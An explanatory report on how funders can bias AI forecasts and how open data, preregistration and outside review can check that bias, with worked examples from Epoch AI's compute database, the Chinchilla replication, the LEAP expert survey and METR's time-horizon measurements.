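# Open data, preregistered forecasts and outside review as safeguards against funder bias in AI forecasting

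## How a funder can influence an AI forecast, and what each safeguard checks

An AI forecast is a prediction, tied to a date, of what AI systems will be able to do, how much computing power developers will put into them, or how they will change the economy and science. Governments, investors and charities use such forecasts to decide when to act and how much to spend.

The simplest kind of forecast is a trend line, which extends past measurements into the future. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI development, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models (the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval from fourfold to sixfold. Extending that trend to 2030 produces a forecast. Other forecasts come from models. An analyst writes down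 assumptions about, for example, chip supply and the pace of research, and a computer program uses them to calculate a date or a range of dates.

A panel's probability comes from people's judgement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods. The median expert on the panel (LEAP) gave a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. FRI had to ask experts because there is no past series of solved Millennium problems to extrapolate from.

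### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is a large funder of Epoch AI, FRI and Metaculus, an online platform where people post probabilities for future events.

Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists $22,732,096 in general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and that funder's grants since June 2022 total about $47.8 million. The page also lists paid or contractual work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the EU AI Office and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It leaves out donations below $70,000 and may omit engagements below $30,000.

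Open Philanthropy recommended $1,071,000 over two years for FRI to set up a panel of AI experts, under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Metaculus received $2,750,000 in April 2024 to improve its platform. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* gives the reason as better forecasts in areas relevant to the funder's own work, such as AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy also published a page about an earlier $100,000 contract with Metaculus on the future of machine learning, but notes there that it typically doesn't publish such pages for contractor agreements, so the public record of who pays whom is probably incomplete.

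These funders say openly that they want forecasts on particular subjects. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* page describes a programme that focused on questions about existential and global catastrophic risks and had made 31 grants worth more than $44 million. Coefficient Giving closed its separate Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026 and now makes its key forecasting grants through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI.

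Funders' preferred answers are harder to identify, but their positions suggest some guesses. A foundation that funds work on AI risk may welcome forecasts that make the risk look near. A developer may want investors to expect fast progress and regulators to expect few hazards, and a government may favour forecasts that support a policy it has already announced. Published results don't always match these guesses. Murphy and colleagues, funded by a programme on AI risk, reported that most of their panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

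Funder bias is a systematic shift in what forecasters ask, find or publish towards what the funder prefers, whether or not anyone intends it. Most of the routes below require no instruction from the funder and no dishonesty from the forecaster.

### One forecast, from commission to publication

In an invented case, a foundation that worries about the speed of AI development pays a small institute to forecast when a developer will first train a model with 10²⁹ FLOP. The foundation never asks for a particular answer. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* page offers commissions of this general kind, including research reports on AI trends, data collection and new benchmarks.

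A funder's influence can begin with hiring. A grant officer choosing between two institutes might pick the one that forecast earlier dates for AI progress because those dates seemed sensible to her. The institute then decides whose judgement to use, and LEAP's results suggest how much that choice can matter. Its median expert expected generative AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. Differences among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant. On this evidence, a funder who wanted a different forecast could change it much more by replacing experts with members of the public than by replacing one type of expert with another.

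A funder can also influence a forecast by choosing the question. "When will a training run reach 10²⁹ FLOP?" presupposes that one will. The foundation could have asked whether growth in compute will stall, or what a model of that size would be able to do. It is often legitimate for a funder to help choose the question. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal for crowd forecasting in US national security, recommends embedding decision-makers in the writing of questions. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools also calls for "action-guiding" questions, since an accurate answer that changes nobody's decision is of little use. But the choice of question also shapes what readers think about. For its fourth LEAP survey, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research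 Institute built the questions around one mechanism, the possibility that AI-driven improvements to AI lead to an explosion of capabilities.

The data come next. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a model that xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The target is 200 times larger. If compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the wait in years is

*t* = ln(200) / ln(*g*),

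which for *g* = 5 gives 3.3 years, or October 2028. Now suppose the institute hears a rumour of another run from the same month, four times as large as Grok 4. Admitting it to the dataset cuts the remaining distance to a factor of 50 and brings the date forward to December 2027. A careful analyst could defend either choice.

The analyst also has to choose the growth rate, which Epoch AI's interval puts anywhere from fourfold to sixfold. Without the rumoured run, fourfold growth puts the date in May 2029 and sixfold growth puts it in June 2028. Including the run with sixfold growth moves the date to September 2027, about 20 months earlier than the slowest forecast. The institute can therefore pick from a range of dates wide enough to matter to a legislature without falsifying anything.

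The institute also has to decide which number to state, and might lead with October 2028 or with "as early as 2027". Real panels' results allow the same choice. On the Millennium Prize question, LEAP's median was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. A press officer could accurately lead with any of these three results.

Last, the institute decides what to publish. Suppose it also ran a version in which electricity shortages slow compute growth and push the date into the 2030s. The foundation likes the main result and pays for a launch event, and nobody finds time to write up the other version. Epoch AI's policy on commissions is to ask whether the work will become public and whether Epoch will keep full editorial independence over publishable outputs. It makes exceptions to publication, for example when it advises governments on sensitive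 topics.

### The three safeguards

Forecasters who use open data and code publish the dataset and program behind a forecast. Outsiders can then do a reanalysis, meaning a new analysis of the same material with the same or different methods. Epoch AI, for instance, releases its database of more than 3,200 machine learning systems under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit.

Preregistration means recording a forecast or analysis plan, with its date, where nobody can alter it after the outcome is known. Someone then rules on what happened (the resolution) and scores the forecast. Coefficient Giving wants the score to come from a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect the best score when they state the probability they believe. Such a rule rewards calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and it also rewards giving high probabilities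 to events that occur.

Outside review means criticism from people who do not answer to the funder or the forecasters and would be glad to find a mistake.

The table lists each point in the invented case where the funder could influence the forecast. For each one, it shows what each safeguard could expose if the forecasters applied it properly.

| Where influence can enter | Open data and code | Forecast recorded in advance | Outside review |
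|---|---|---|---|
| Who is hired | Nothing | A lean in the team's past forecasts, once enough of them have resolved | A team or panel with one-sided views, if its membership is public |
| Which question is asked | Nothing about questions left out | Later changes of wording, but not a slanted original choice | Slanted wording and obvious missing questions |
| Which data are included | The effect of adding or dropping data | Departures from a lodged rule for inclusion | Doubtful inclusions, if the reviewer can see the data |
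| Which parameters are chosen | The effect of other values | Departures from a lodged plan | Implausible values, if the authors state them |
| Which number is stated | A headline that differs from the full results | A headline that differs from the lodged forecast | A headline that the results do not support |
| What is published | Nothing about work that stays private | Missing results, if the plan was lodged publicly | Gaps that a well-informed reviewer thinks to ask about |

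Open data and code are most useful for checking the middle of the process. In the invented case, a sceptic with the spreadsheet could, in an afternoon, remove the rumoured run, change *g* from 6 to 4 and see the date move by 20 months. But she would learn nothing from it about the institute that the foundation passed over, or about the version with power shortages.

Preregistration is the only one of the three safeguards that can leave evidence of unpublished work, and only if the institute registered a plan that covered it. It is also slow, because a forecast for October 2028 can't be scored before that month, and the legislature will have voted by then.

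Outside review can partly check every kind of influence in the table, depending on how much the reviewer can see and how carefully she looks. Even a diligent reviewer starts with a forecast that a funder chose to pay for, and she will seldom see the proposals that the funder turned down.

### Checkable, accurate, independent

People who defend a forecast often run together three claims that need different evidence.

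A forecast is checkable if an outsider can retrace how the forecasters reached it or can later establish whether it came true. It is accurate if its probabilities score well against what happens. Nobody can know that beforehand, and a single outcome hardly settles it, since a forecaster who gave an event a 30% chance was not wrong just because it happened. The forecasters are independent if they could and would have published an answer the funder disliked.

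A forecast can be accurate, independent or open to checking without being the other two. The hypothetical institute could publish every line of its code and still be wrong about 2028. An engineer at an AI company may forecast her employer's next training run better than any outsider because she has seen the purchase orders, but she isn't independent or free to share her evidence. A retired physicist with no funder can publish a badly wrong forecast in a blog post that nobody can check.

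Independence is the hardest of the three to establish from outside. Epoch AI says that it always wants to be able to state what it believes, whoever funded the research, and it discloses its larger donors and clients. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, because it reasons that they would gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most. This gives it a financial interest in AI growth that no donor imposed. Disclosure can help readers see where to look for a slant, though not whether one exists, and it has to come in time to be useful. In *What is Epoch?*, the institute calls its handling of the disclosure that OpenAI had funded its FrontierMath benchmark a mistake.

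Nor can the discovery of an error. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, took apart one figure in FRI's report on its panel. FRI had written that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" AI progress scenario by 2030. The survey had in fact asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events. To see why the difference matters, take a panellist who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% of them to choose it even if it does not. Her best estimate of the "rapid" share is then

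0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36,

or 36%, well above her own probability. Read backwards, an answer of 23% would usually imply a belief in rapid progress of less than 23%. At least one respondent later said that he had misread the question, so it is unclear what the average measures.

This episode is good evidence that outside review can find a mistake in a well-staffed project, but very weak evidence of funder bias. The grounds for suspicion are that the money came from a programme on AI risk and that the misstatement probably made rapid progress look likelier than the experts thought it was. But FRI had an ordinary reason for asking the question indirectly. It wanted an answer it could score in 2030, when people may still disagree about which scenario came true. It also corrected the wording after titotal and another critic, Yarrow Bouchard, pressed the point. And the report's broader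 finding, that experts expect much slower progress than AI company leaders do, made rapid progress look less likely.

Bouchard also objected to the question itself. Even the "slow" scenario had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030, while forecasters on Metaculus predicted a reliable general household robot in mid-2032. If the slowest scenario is already ambitious, respondents may forecast faster progress than they otherwise would. However, FRI asked only which scenario matched best, so people who expected slower progress than any scenario described could still choose the slow one. Even if the scenarios did shift the answers, we would not know why FRI wrote them that way.

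Evidence of funder bias would have to be a pattern of errors, because a single error that shifts a forecast would favour the funder about half the time by chance. Five independent errors that all favour the funder would be stronger evidence, since chance alone would produce that result about once in 32 times. This calculation assumes that critics look equally hard for errors in both directions, and critics who already distrust a funder have little reason to do so.

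## How Epoch AI's open databases can be checked

Much of the public evidence on how fast training compute is growing comes from Epoch AI's database of AI models. Anyone can download it, so it is a good test of how far open data lets an outsider retrace a trend. The easiest entry to follow is Llama 2 70B, a language model Meta released in July 2023, because Meta published unusually full details of its training and Epoch AI uses it as the worked example in its documentation.

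### From Meta's paper to a row in the database

According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page, a model can enter the database if it has reliable documentation, it learns from data, and somebody has trained it. Staff then mark it as notable if it meets any of several criteria, including more than 5,000 citations, more than one million monthly users, the best performance to date on a recognised test, and historical significance. A model also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Staff can add others at their discretion.

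Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the database's fields, lists four grounds for including Llama 2 70B: citations, use, cost and historical significance. Outsiders can check the citation count, which the guide gives as 16,911. The cost, about $1.10 million, barely exceeds the threshold and is Epoch AI's own estimate, and historical significance is a matter of opinion. A model needs only one ground to qualify, so the citation count is enough to justify this entry. A model that qualified only at the staff's discretion would be easier to dispute.

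The choice matters because analysts often use only the notable models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) used 296 of them to forecast how many models will pass various compute thresholds by 2028. It treats its median counts as lower bounds because the notability criteria leave out many smaller models.

Some of Epoch AI's criteria differ between its pages. Its public data page still gives 1,000 citations as the threshold for notability. That page and the overview, *Data on AI Models* (2025), define a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released, but Epoch AI's field guide uses the top five. The trend can have a different slope for the top five than for the top ten, so anyone reusing the "frontier" rows should check which rule produced them.

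Nearly every row links to a source, and many have notes explaining the staff's reasoning. But only 1,429 of 3,731 models, or 38%, have a figure for training compute. Epoch AI's *Database updates* page says that staff often leave the figure blank at first and fill it in after further work. Someone therefore decides which models deserve that work. Outsiders can count the blanks and look for models missing from the database, and Epoch AI at one time paid people who found missing models.

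### Two estimates of one training run

When a developer doesn't report training compute, Epoch AI mainly uses two methods, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* page sets out. One is to count the operations:

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is training compute, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training, including repeats if it goes through the data more than once. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

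Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and went once through 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

The other method starts from the hardware:

*C* = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical top speed that the training run achieves. It is typically 30–50% in large runs, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100 chip. Epoch AI's note on the entry takes a peak speed of 311.84 trillion operations per second and assumes 40% utilisation:

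1,720,320 × 3,600 × (311.84 × 10¹²) × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP

The factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds. The two results differ by only 9%, which is reassuring because they start from different facts. A false token count or a false chip count would affect only one of them.

The value in the database is 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches neither result. Epoch AI says it prefers counting operations when it has enough information, which would have given 8.4 × 10²³. The recorded value is close to the average of the two results, but the note leaves out how staff arrived at it.

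The row also gives a utilisation of 0.4191975017, but this can't independently confirm the compute value, because Epoch AI almost certainly calculated it from that value. At 312 trillion operations per second, Meta's chip-hours could have produced at most about 1.932 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing the compute value, 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, by the unrounded maximum gives a result that matches the listed utilisation to all ten digits.

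These are small matters that no forecast depends on, but they show how closely an outsider can check an entry when the developer has published the inputs.

### When the developer publishes little

Epoch AI gives most entries a confidence label. "Confident" means a 90% confidence interval from a third of the recorded value to three times it. The factor is 10 for "Likely" and about 30 for "Speculative". The label describes whichever of compute, parameter count and dataset size is least certain. Llama 2 70B is labelled "Confident", so its compute interval runs from 2.7 × 10²³ to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far wider than the gap between the two methods' estimates.

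GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a harder case. Epoch AI used secondhand reports to make a rough guess at the hardware and training time, and it lists GPT-4 as an example of a model with a Speculative estimate. The top of a Speculative range is roughly 900 times the bottom. Epoch AI puts a small question mark beside such models on its graphs.

If even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI may estimate a model's compute from its scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). For each of many benchmarks, its staff fit a curve relating compute to scores, using models whose compute they know, and read off how much compute the model probably needed. Epoch AI warns researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two. The database records the method used for each estimate, so researchers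 can filter these out.

An outsider can redo the arithmetic behind a compute estimate for a closed model and read the news reports it relies on, but can't check whether a leaked chip count is right. Two careful analysts could start from the same leak, make different but defensible assumptions, and publish estimates that differ several-fold. It would therefore be very hard to detect whether the funder's or the analyst's own preference for one answer had influenced an estimate. Developers disclose little about the compute behind their newest models, so the weakest estimates tend to be the most recent ones, which are the starting point for forecasts.

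### Audits, error reports and revisions

Epoch AI used to publish more about how it checks entries. The *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, asked reviewers to consider whether a model's compute looked out of line with that of other models from the same year, and to spot-check entries from people new to the work. Reviewers did not have to repeat every calculation. Staff gave faulty entries the status "Wrong" and kept them out of the database view of notable systems.

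The current overview mentions processes for auditing accuracy, but Epoch AI's page on recurring work covers only new entries, citation counts and the hosted files. Epoch AI has published one error rate, for the language model it uses to classify the number format of each training run. The format matters because a chip's peak speed depends on it. Epoch AI found that the classifications were wrong 4% of the time on a test set of 192 models.

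Readers report mistakes by email, so other readers don't see the reports or the replies. Epoch AI's *Changelog* has three entries, from June 2024 to July 2025, which describe changes to the documentation, layout and field definitions but none to an individual model's estimate.

Epoch AI updates the downloadable file, a CSV that any spreadsheet program can open, every day. Someone who wants to know whether Epoch raised or lowered an estimate last year therefore needs a copy from last year. The licence allows anyone to keep and republish dated copies with credit. Without old copies, an outsider can check today's numbers but not how they have changed, and a run of revisions in one direction might point to funder bias.

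### What a biased estimate does to a trend

Suppose that compute appears to grow fivefold a year for five years, a total increase of 5⁵, or 3,125 times. Now suppose that the first estimate is right but the last is three times too high. The true increase is 3,125 ÷ 3, or about 1,042 times, and true annual growth is

5 ÷ 3^(1/5) ≈ 4.0

The table repeats the calculation for an error at the limit of each confidence label.

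| Label of the last model | Size of error | True annual growth if the estimate is too high | True annual growth if it is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x | 4.0x | 6.2x |
| Likely | 10x | 3.2x | 7.9x |
| Speculative | 30x | 2.5x | 9.9x |

If the compute estimate for the last model is wrong, a forecast that starts from that model has both the wrong starting point and the wrong growth rate. For a hypothetical model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP, fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 gave a date of October 2028. If the estimate for Grok 4 were three times too high, the target would be 600 times Grok 4's compute instead of 200 times. With fourfold annual growth, developers would then reach it in about February 2030, 16 months later.

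Analysts rarely draw a trend through only two points, however, and a single error has less effect when there are more models. To study how long developers spend on training runs, Epoch AI's *Longest training run* used 38 language models released after 2020. Each had an estimated training time and was among the five largest models by compute at its release. If 38 models were spread evenly over five years and only the last one's estimate were three times too high, a standard regression would show fivefold annual growth when the true rate was about 4.8-fold.

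Including more models does not help if the errors share a cause. If every estimate is too high by the same factor, the slope is still correct. But if the estimates start out accurate and drift steadily upwards until the latest are three times too high, the true growth rate is again 4.0, however many models the analyst includes.

A drift like this could easily arise as developers disclose less and analysts replace reported numbers with assumptions. Even an analyst who stayed within the typical range could cause it. If their assumed utilisation gradually rose from the correct 30% to 50%, the top of that range, they would report fivefold growth when the true growth was 4.5-fold. An outsider with the file can test for this by refitting the line after dropping the Speculative rows or replacing all the assumed utilisations with one value.

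### Outsiders who disputed Epoch AI's conclusions

Open data has led to at least one serious dispute with Epoch AI's researchers about algorithmic progress, the improvements in methods and data that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. A 2024 paper led by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023.

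In December 2025 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, published a much higher figure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each level of capability, the researcher picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast the required compute fell. The median fall across levels was 16-fold per year, and an average using weights the researcher chose subjectively was about 60-fold.

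The choice of average alone changed the answer almost fourfold. The comparison with Ho's paper is also imperfect, because Ho's team studied pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, up to 2023, while MIRI's figures cover 2023 to 2025 and include later stages. MIRI's figures also measure how little computing power developers need to catch up with a capability that someone else has already reached, which they can do partly by training on a stronger model's outputs. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, agreed in a comment that threefold was too low for catch-up progress, though he thought the post's estimate was too high.

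Another Epoch AI paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), had already used a similar method and found yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. It calls the method "quite unreliable" because it has so few data points.

Another critic, Parker Whitfill, questioned a paper in which one of Epoch AI's authors had assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate might instead be as much as nine times lower. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the author conceded that this was potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" and gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

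Funder bias is hard to see in this episode. A funder worried about AI risk would presumably have welcomed an estimate higher than threefold, and the critics disagreed about whether the estimate was too high or too low. Open data did not settle the question. MIRI's researcher relied on Epoch AI's compute estimates, so any error in them carried over into the rival analysis.

### The errors in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper

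Epoch AI's researchers have also reviewed other groups' work as outsiders. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They had trained more than 400 language models to work out how a developer with a fixed compute budget should divide it between a larger model and more training data. They used the answer to build Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

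Hoffmann's team estimated the best division in three ways. The third was to fit an equation to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *N* and *D* are the numbers of parameters and tokens, as before. *E* is the loss that would remain with a model and dataset of unlimited size. The other two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow. Researchers elsewhere used the fitted values to forecast the returns from more compute.

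In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the third method without the underlying data. They converted a scatter plot from the original paper into a format that stores each dot's exact position and colour. The position gave the model's size and training compute, and the colour gave its loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 training runs, excluded five outliers and fitted the same equation to the other 240.

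The new fit was much better than DeepMind's and gave a different recommendation. DeepMind's published equation implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new fit implied about 20, in line with the other two methods and with Chinchilla itself. With Chinchilla's training compute, 70 tokens per parameter would have meant a model of about 37 billion parameters, roughly half Chinchilla's actual size.

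DeepMind's narrow confidence intervals were another warning sign. The best model size grows with compute raised to a power *a*, and Hoffmann's team put *a* between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues used 240 runs and got an interval about 50 times wider. Intervals narrow with the square root of the number of observations, so matching DeepMind's precision would take 50², or 2,500, times as many runs, which is about 600,000. DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

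After the first version of the replication came out, Sebastian Borgeaud, one of DeepMind's lead authors, explained that the team had averaged the errors across all the training runs instead of adding them up. This made the program that searched for the best values stop before it reached the best fit. The program also stopped early when the team reran it to measure uncertainty, so the values hardly moved from their starting points and the intervals came out far too narrow.

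Rounding also made the published equation less accurate. The paper gave β as 0.28, but Besiroglu and colleagues found the value 0.2849 in comments that DeepMind had left in the paper's source file. For a dataset of 10¹¹ tokens, the difference changes the data term by 13%.

Epoch AI had an interest in the result, because some of its own work had used the faulty values. Besiroglu and colleagues listed several examples, including an upper limit on the compute needed to train a model that could replace human researchers. The practical advice in DeepMind's paper was still sound, because two of its three methods had been correct. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested that advice against various changes to the original analysis and found it robust.

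The reanalysis also depended on luck, because DeepMind had published the plot in a format that preserves the coordinates of every dot. If the plot had been an ordinary image, recovering the data would have been much harder, and the error might have stayed in other people's forecasts for years.

Besiroglu and colleagues released their reconstructed data and code, and within days a blogger found what looked like a mistake in them. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (2024), on the blog The Shape of Code, reports model sizes that differ from Epoch AI's by about 10%. The blogger had assumed that a line on the plot marked 40 billion parameters and measured from it. Besiroglu replied that the line was at 39.5 or 39.6 billion, and the blogger then used a neighbouring plot to place it at 39.554 billion.

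The post still offers "corrected" coordinates, but they put the line at exactly 40 billion. Anyone can check from the code that Epoch AI's reading was right. In Epoch AI's version, a tenfold change in model size takes up 97.42 units on the vertical axis, so a line at 39.554 billion should be 39.24 units below the one at 100 billion, and it is. Even with the blogger's coordinates, β stayed at 0.37 and the other values moved by less than one standard error.

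## What outsiders found in METR's published results and the AI 2027 code

Forecasts of what AI models will be able to do often start from test results rather than the compute used to train the models. Many of these results come from METR, a nonprofit that studies how much work AI systems can do on their own. In The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, an edited 2026 interview with two METR researchers, the host recalls Daniel Kokotajlo calling METR's results probably the most important piece of evidence on AI timelines. Kokotajlo co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, and the forecasting model behind its dates uses METR's measurements. METR and the AI 2027 team published their code, and outsiders have examined it.

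### From test scores to a trend

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model usually finishes much sooner.

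METR's current test, version 1.1, has 228 tasks that take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. For most of the 228 tasks, METR paid skilled people to do the task and took the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. AI models attempt every task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

The analysis has two stages. METR first fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

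*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of

*h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's curve has an *h* of about 12 hours and a β of roughly 0.6, so the 80% horizon is only about 1 hour 10 minutes.

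In the second stage, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. In the figures METR published with version 1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had a horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) had one of 320 minutes. Between these two models, the horizon doubled 2.4 times in 273 days, or once every 113 days. METR fits its line to more models than these two. The original paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, while version 1.1 gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

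METR's public repository holds the analysis code and the results for both versions of the test. It also gives a human time for every task and shows whether METR measured or estimated it. Outsiders can use this material to redo both stages of the analysis. The repository omits the individual people's times and most of the tasks, which METR keeps private so that developers can't train on them.

### Four curves through the same results

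The second stage assumes exponential growth. Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) tested that assumption by merging the two stages into one statistical model. Moss took the model from educational testing, where examiners compare students who have answered different questions. It assigns an ability to each AI model and a difficulty to each task. Longer tasks are harder on average, but two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

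Moss then modelled the growth of ability over time with four curves. One corresponds to METR's exponential growth. A quadratic and a power law allow growth to accelerate, and an S-shaped curve levels off. All four fitted the results about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

| Curve | Mean date for a one-month horizon | Mean date for a 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
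|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |

The S-shaped curve almost never reached either horizon. Moss chose 125 years because the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has used it as a threshold for fully automated coding.

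Going from one month to 125 years is a 1,500-fold increase, or about 10.6 doublings. Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months on the exponential curve, so this last stretch takes nearly four years. It takes about two years on the quadratic curve. The curves reach a one-month horizon ten months apart and a 125-year horizon 31 months apart, and the existing results don't show which curve to use.

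Kwa replied that METR had results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that the other curves would probably fit those early models badly. He guessed that an exponential or a slightly faster power law would fit best over the whole period. Moss had used only version 1.1, which starts with GPT-4 in 2023. He reran the analysis with the older results added, and the four curves still fitted about equally well. The early models did put a visible kink in the trend, which no single smooth curve fits well.

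METR's position on S-shaped curves is close to Moss's. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects them because horizons have shown no sign of slowing, but also warns that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential. Tiny differences in the data can therefore produce very different estimates of the ceiling. If so, the absence of a slowdown so far is only weak evidence against a later one.

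Moss's other main claim, which fared worse, was that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long because METR had calculated them for a task of typical difficulty. Suppose a model's chances of completing three one-hour tasks are 98%, 80% and 20%. Its chance on the task of middle difficulty is 80%, but its chance on one picked at random is only 66%. Real tasks do vary this much. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

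Kwa answered that METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, so hard tasks already pull the curve down. Moss conceded that he had been wrong to say METR's method measured typical difficulty, although he doubted that it measured the difficulty of a random task either. For the newest model in the comparison, his figure for a random task was about 5 minutes, while METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR suggested that the gap arose partly because Moss had treated estimated task lengths like measured ones, so errors in METR's estimates made tasks of the same length look more different in difficulty than they were. The statistician's model handled tasks with estimated and measured lengths separately and gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

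In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (2026), a self-published analysis, Gabor Gulyas replaced the logistic curves in the first stage with curves that can take any shape as long as success never rises with task length. His version predicted results left out of the fit somewhat better. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.112 against 0.121 for the logistic curves, and lower is better. The doubling time hardly changed, at 130 days instead of 121, but individual horizons changed much more. Gulyas put GPT-5 at 1.8 hours, half the 3.6 hours in METR's version 1.1 figures.

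### The penalty in METR's code

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the first stage. Its program penalized large values of β, a common way to keep a fitted curve from becoming too extreme, but the penalty made every curve too shallow.

A curve that is too shallow overestimates a strong model's 50% horizon. Most of the tasks are shorter than that horizon, so the data fix the upper part of the curve and the program extrapolates the rest. If the data put the 80% horizon at 70 minutes, a β of 0.60 gives a 50% horizon of 11.8 hours, while a shallower curve with a β of 0.56 gives 13.9 hours, which is 18% longer.

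In a note for METR, Alexander Barry reported that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The penalty had tended to make weak models' 50% horizons too short, so the mistake also slightly exaggerated growth. If the horizon of the last model in a two-year series falls by 20% and that of the first doesn't change, a doubling time of 120 days becomes about 127 days.

METR credits nobody with finding the mistake, either in Barry's note or in its log of updates. An outsider could have found it in the public code, but neither record shows that one did.

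Barry also tried about a dozen other reasonable ways to analyse the same results. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was the longest at the time and so depended most on extrapolation.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None, after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a pass | About 9 h |
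| Adjust for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only the private tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Use only the private tasks and adjust for errors | 5 h 20 min |

Giving the model extra passes on short tasks shortens its horizon by a quarter, although better results would seem to lengthen it. AI models sometimes fail very easy tasks, on which a steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success. The program fits these failures by flattening the whole curve, which then falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures lets it fit a steeper curve, which reaches 50% at a shorter length.

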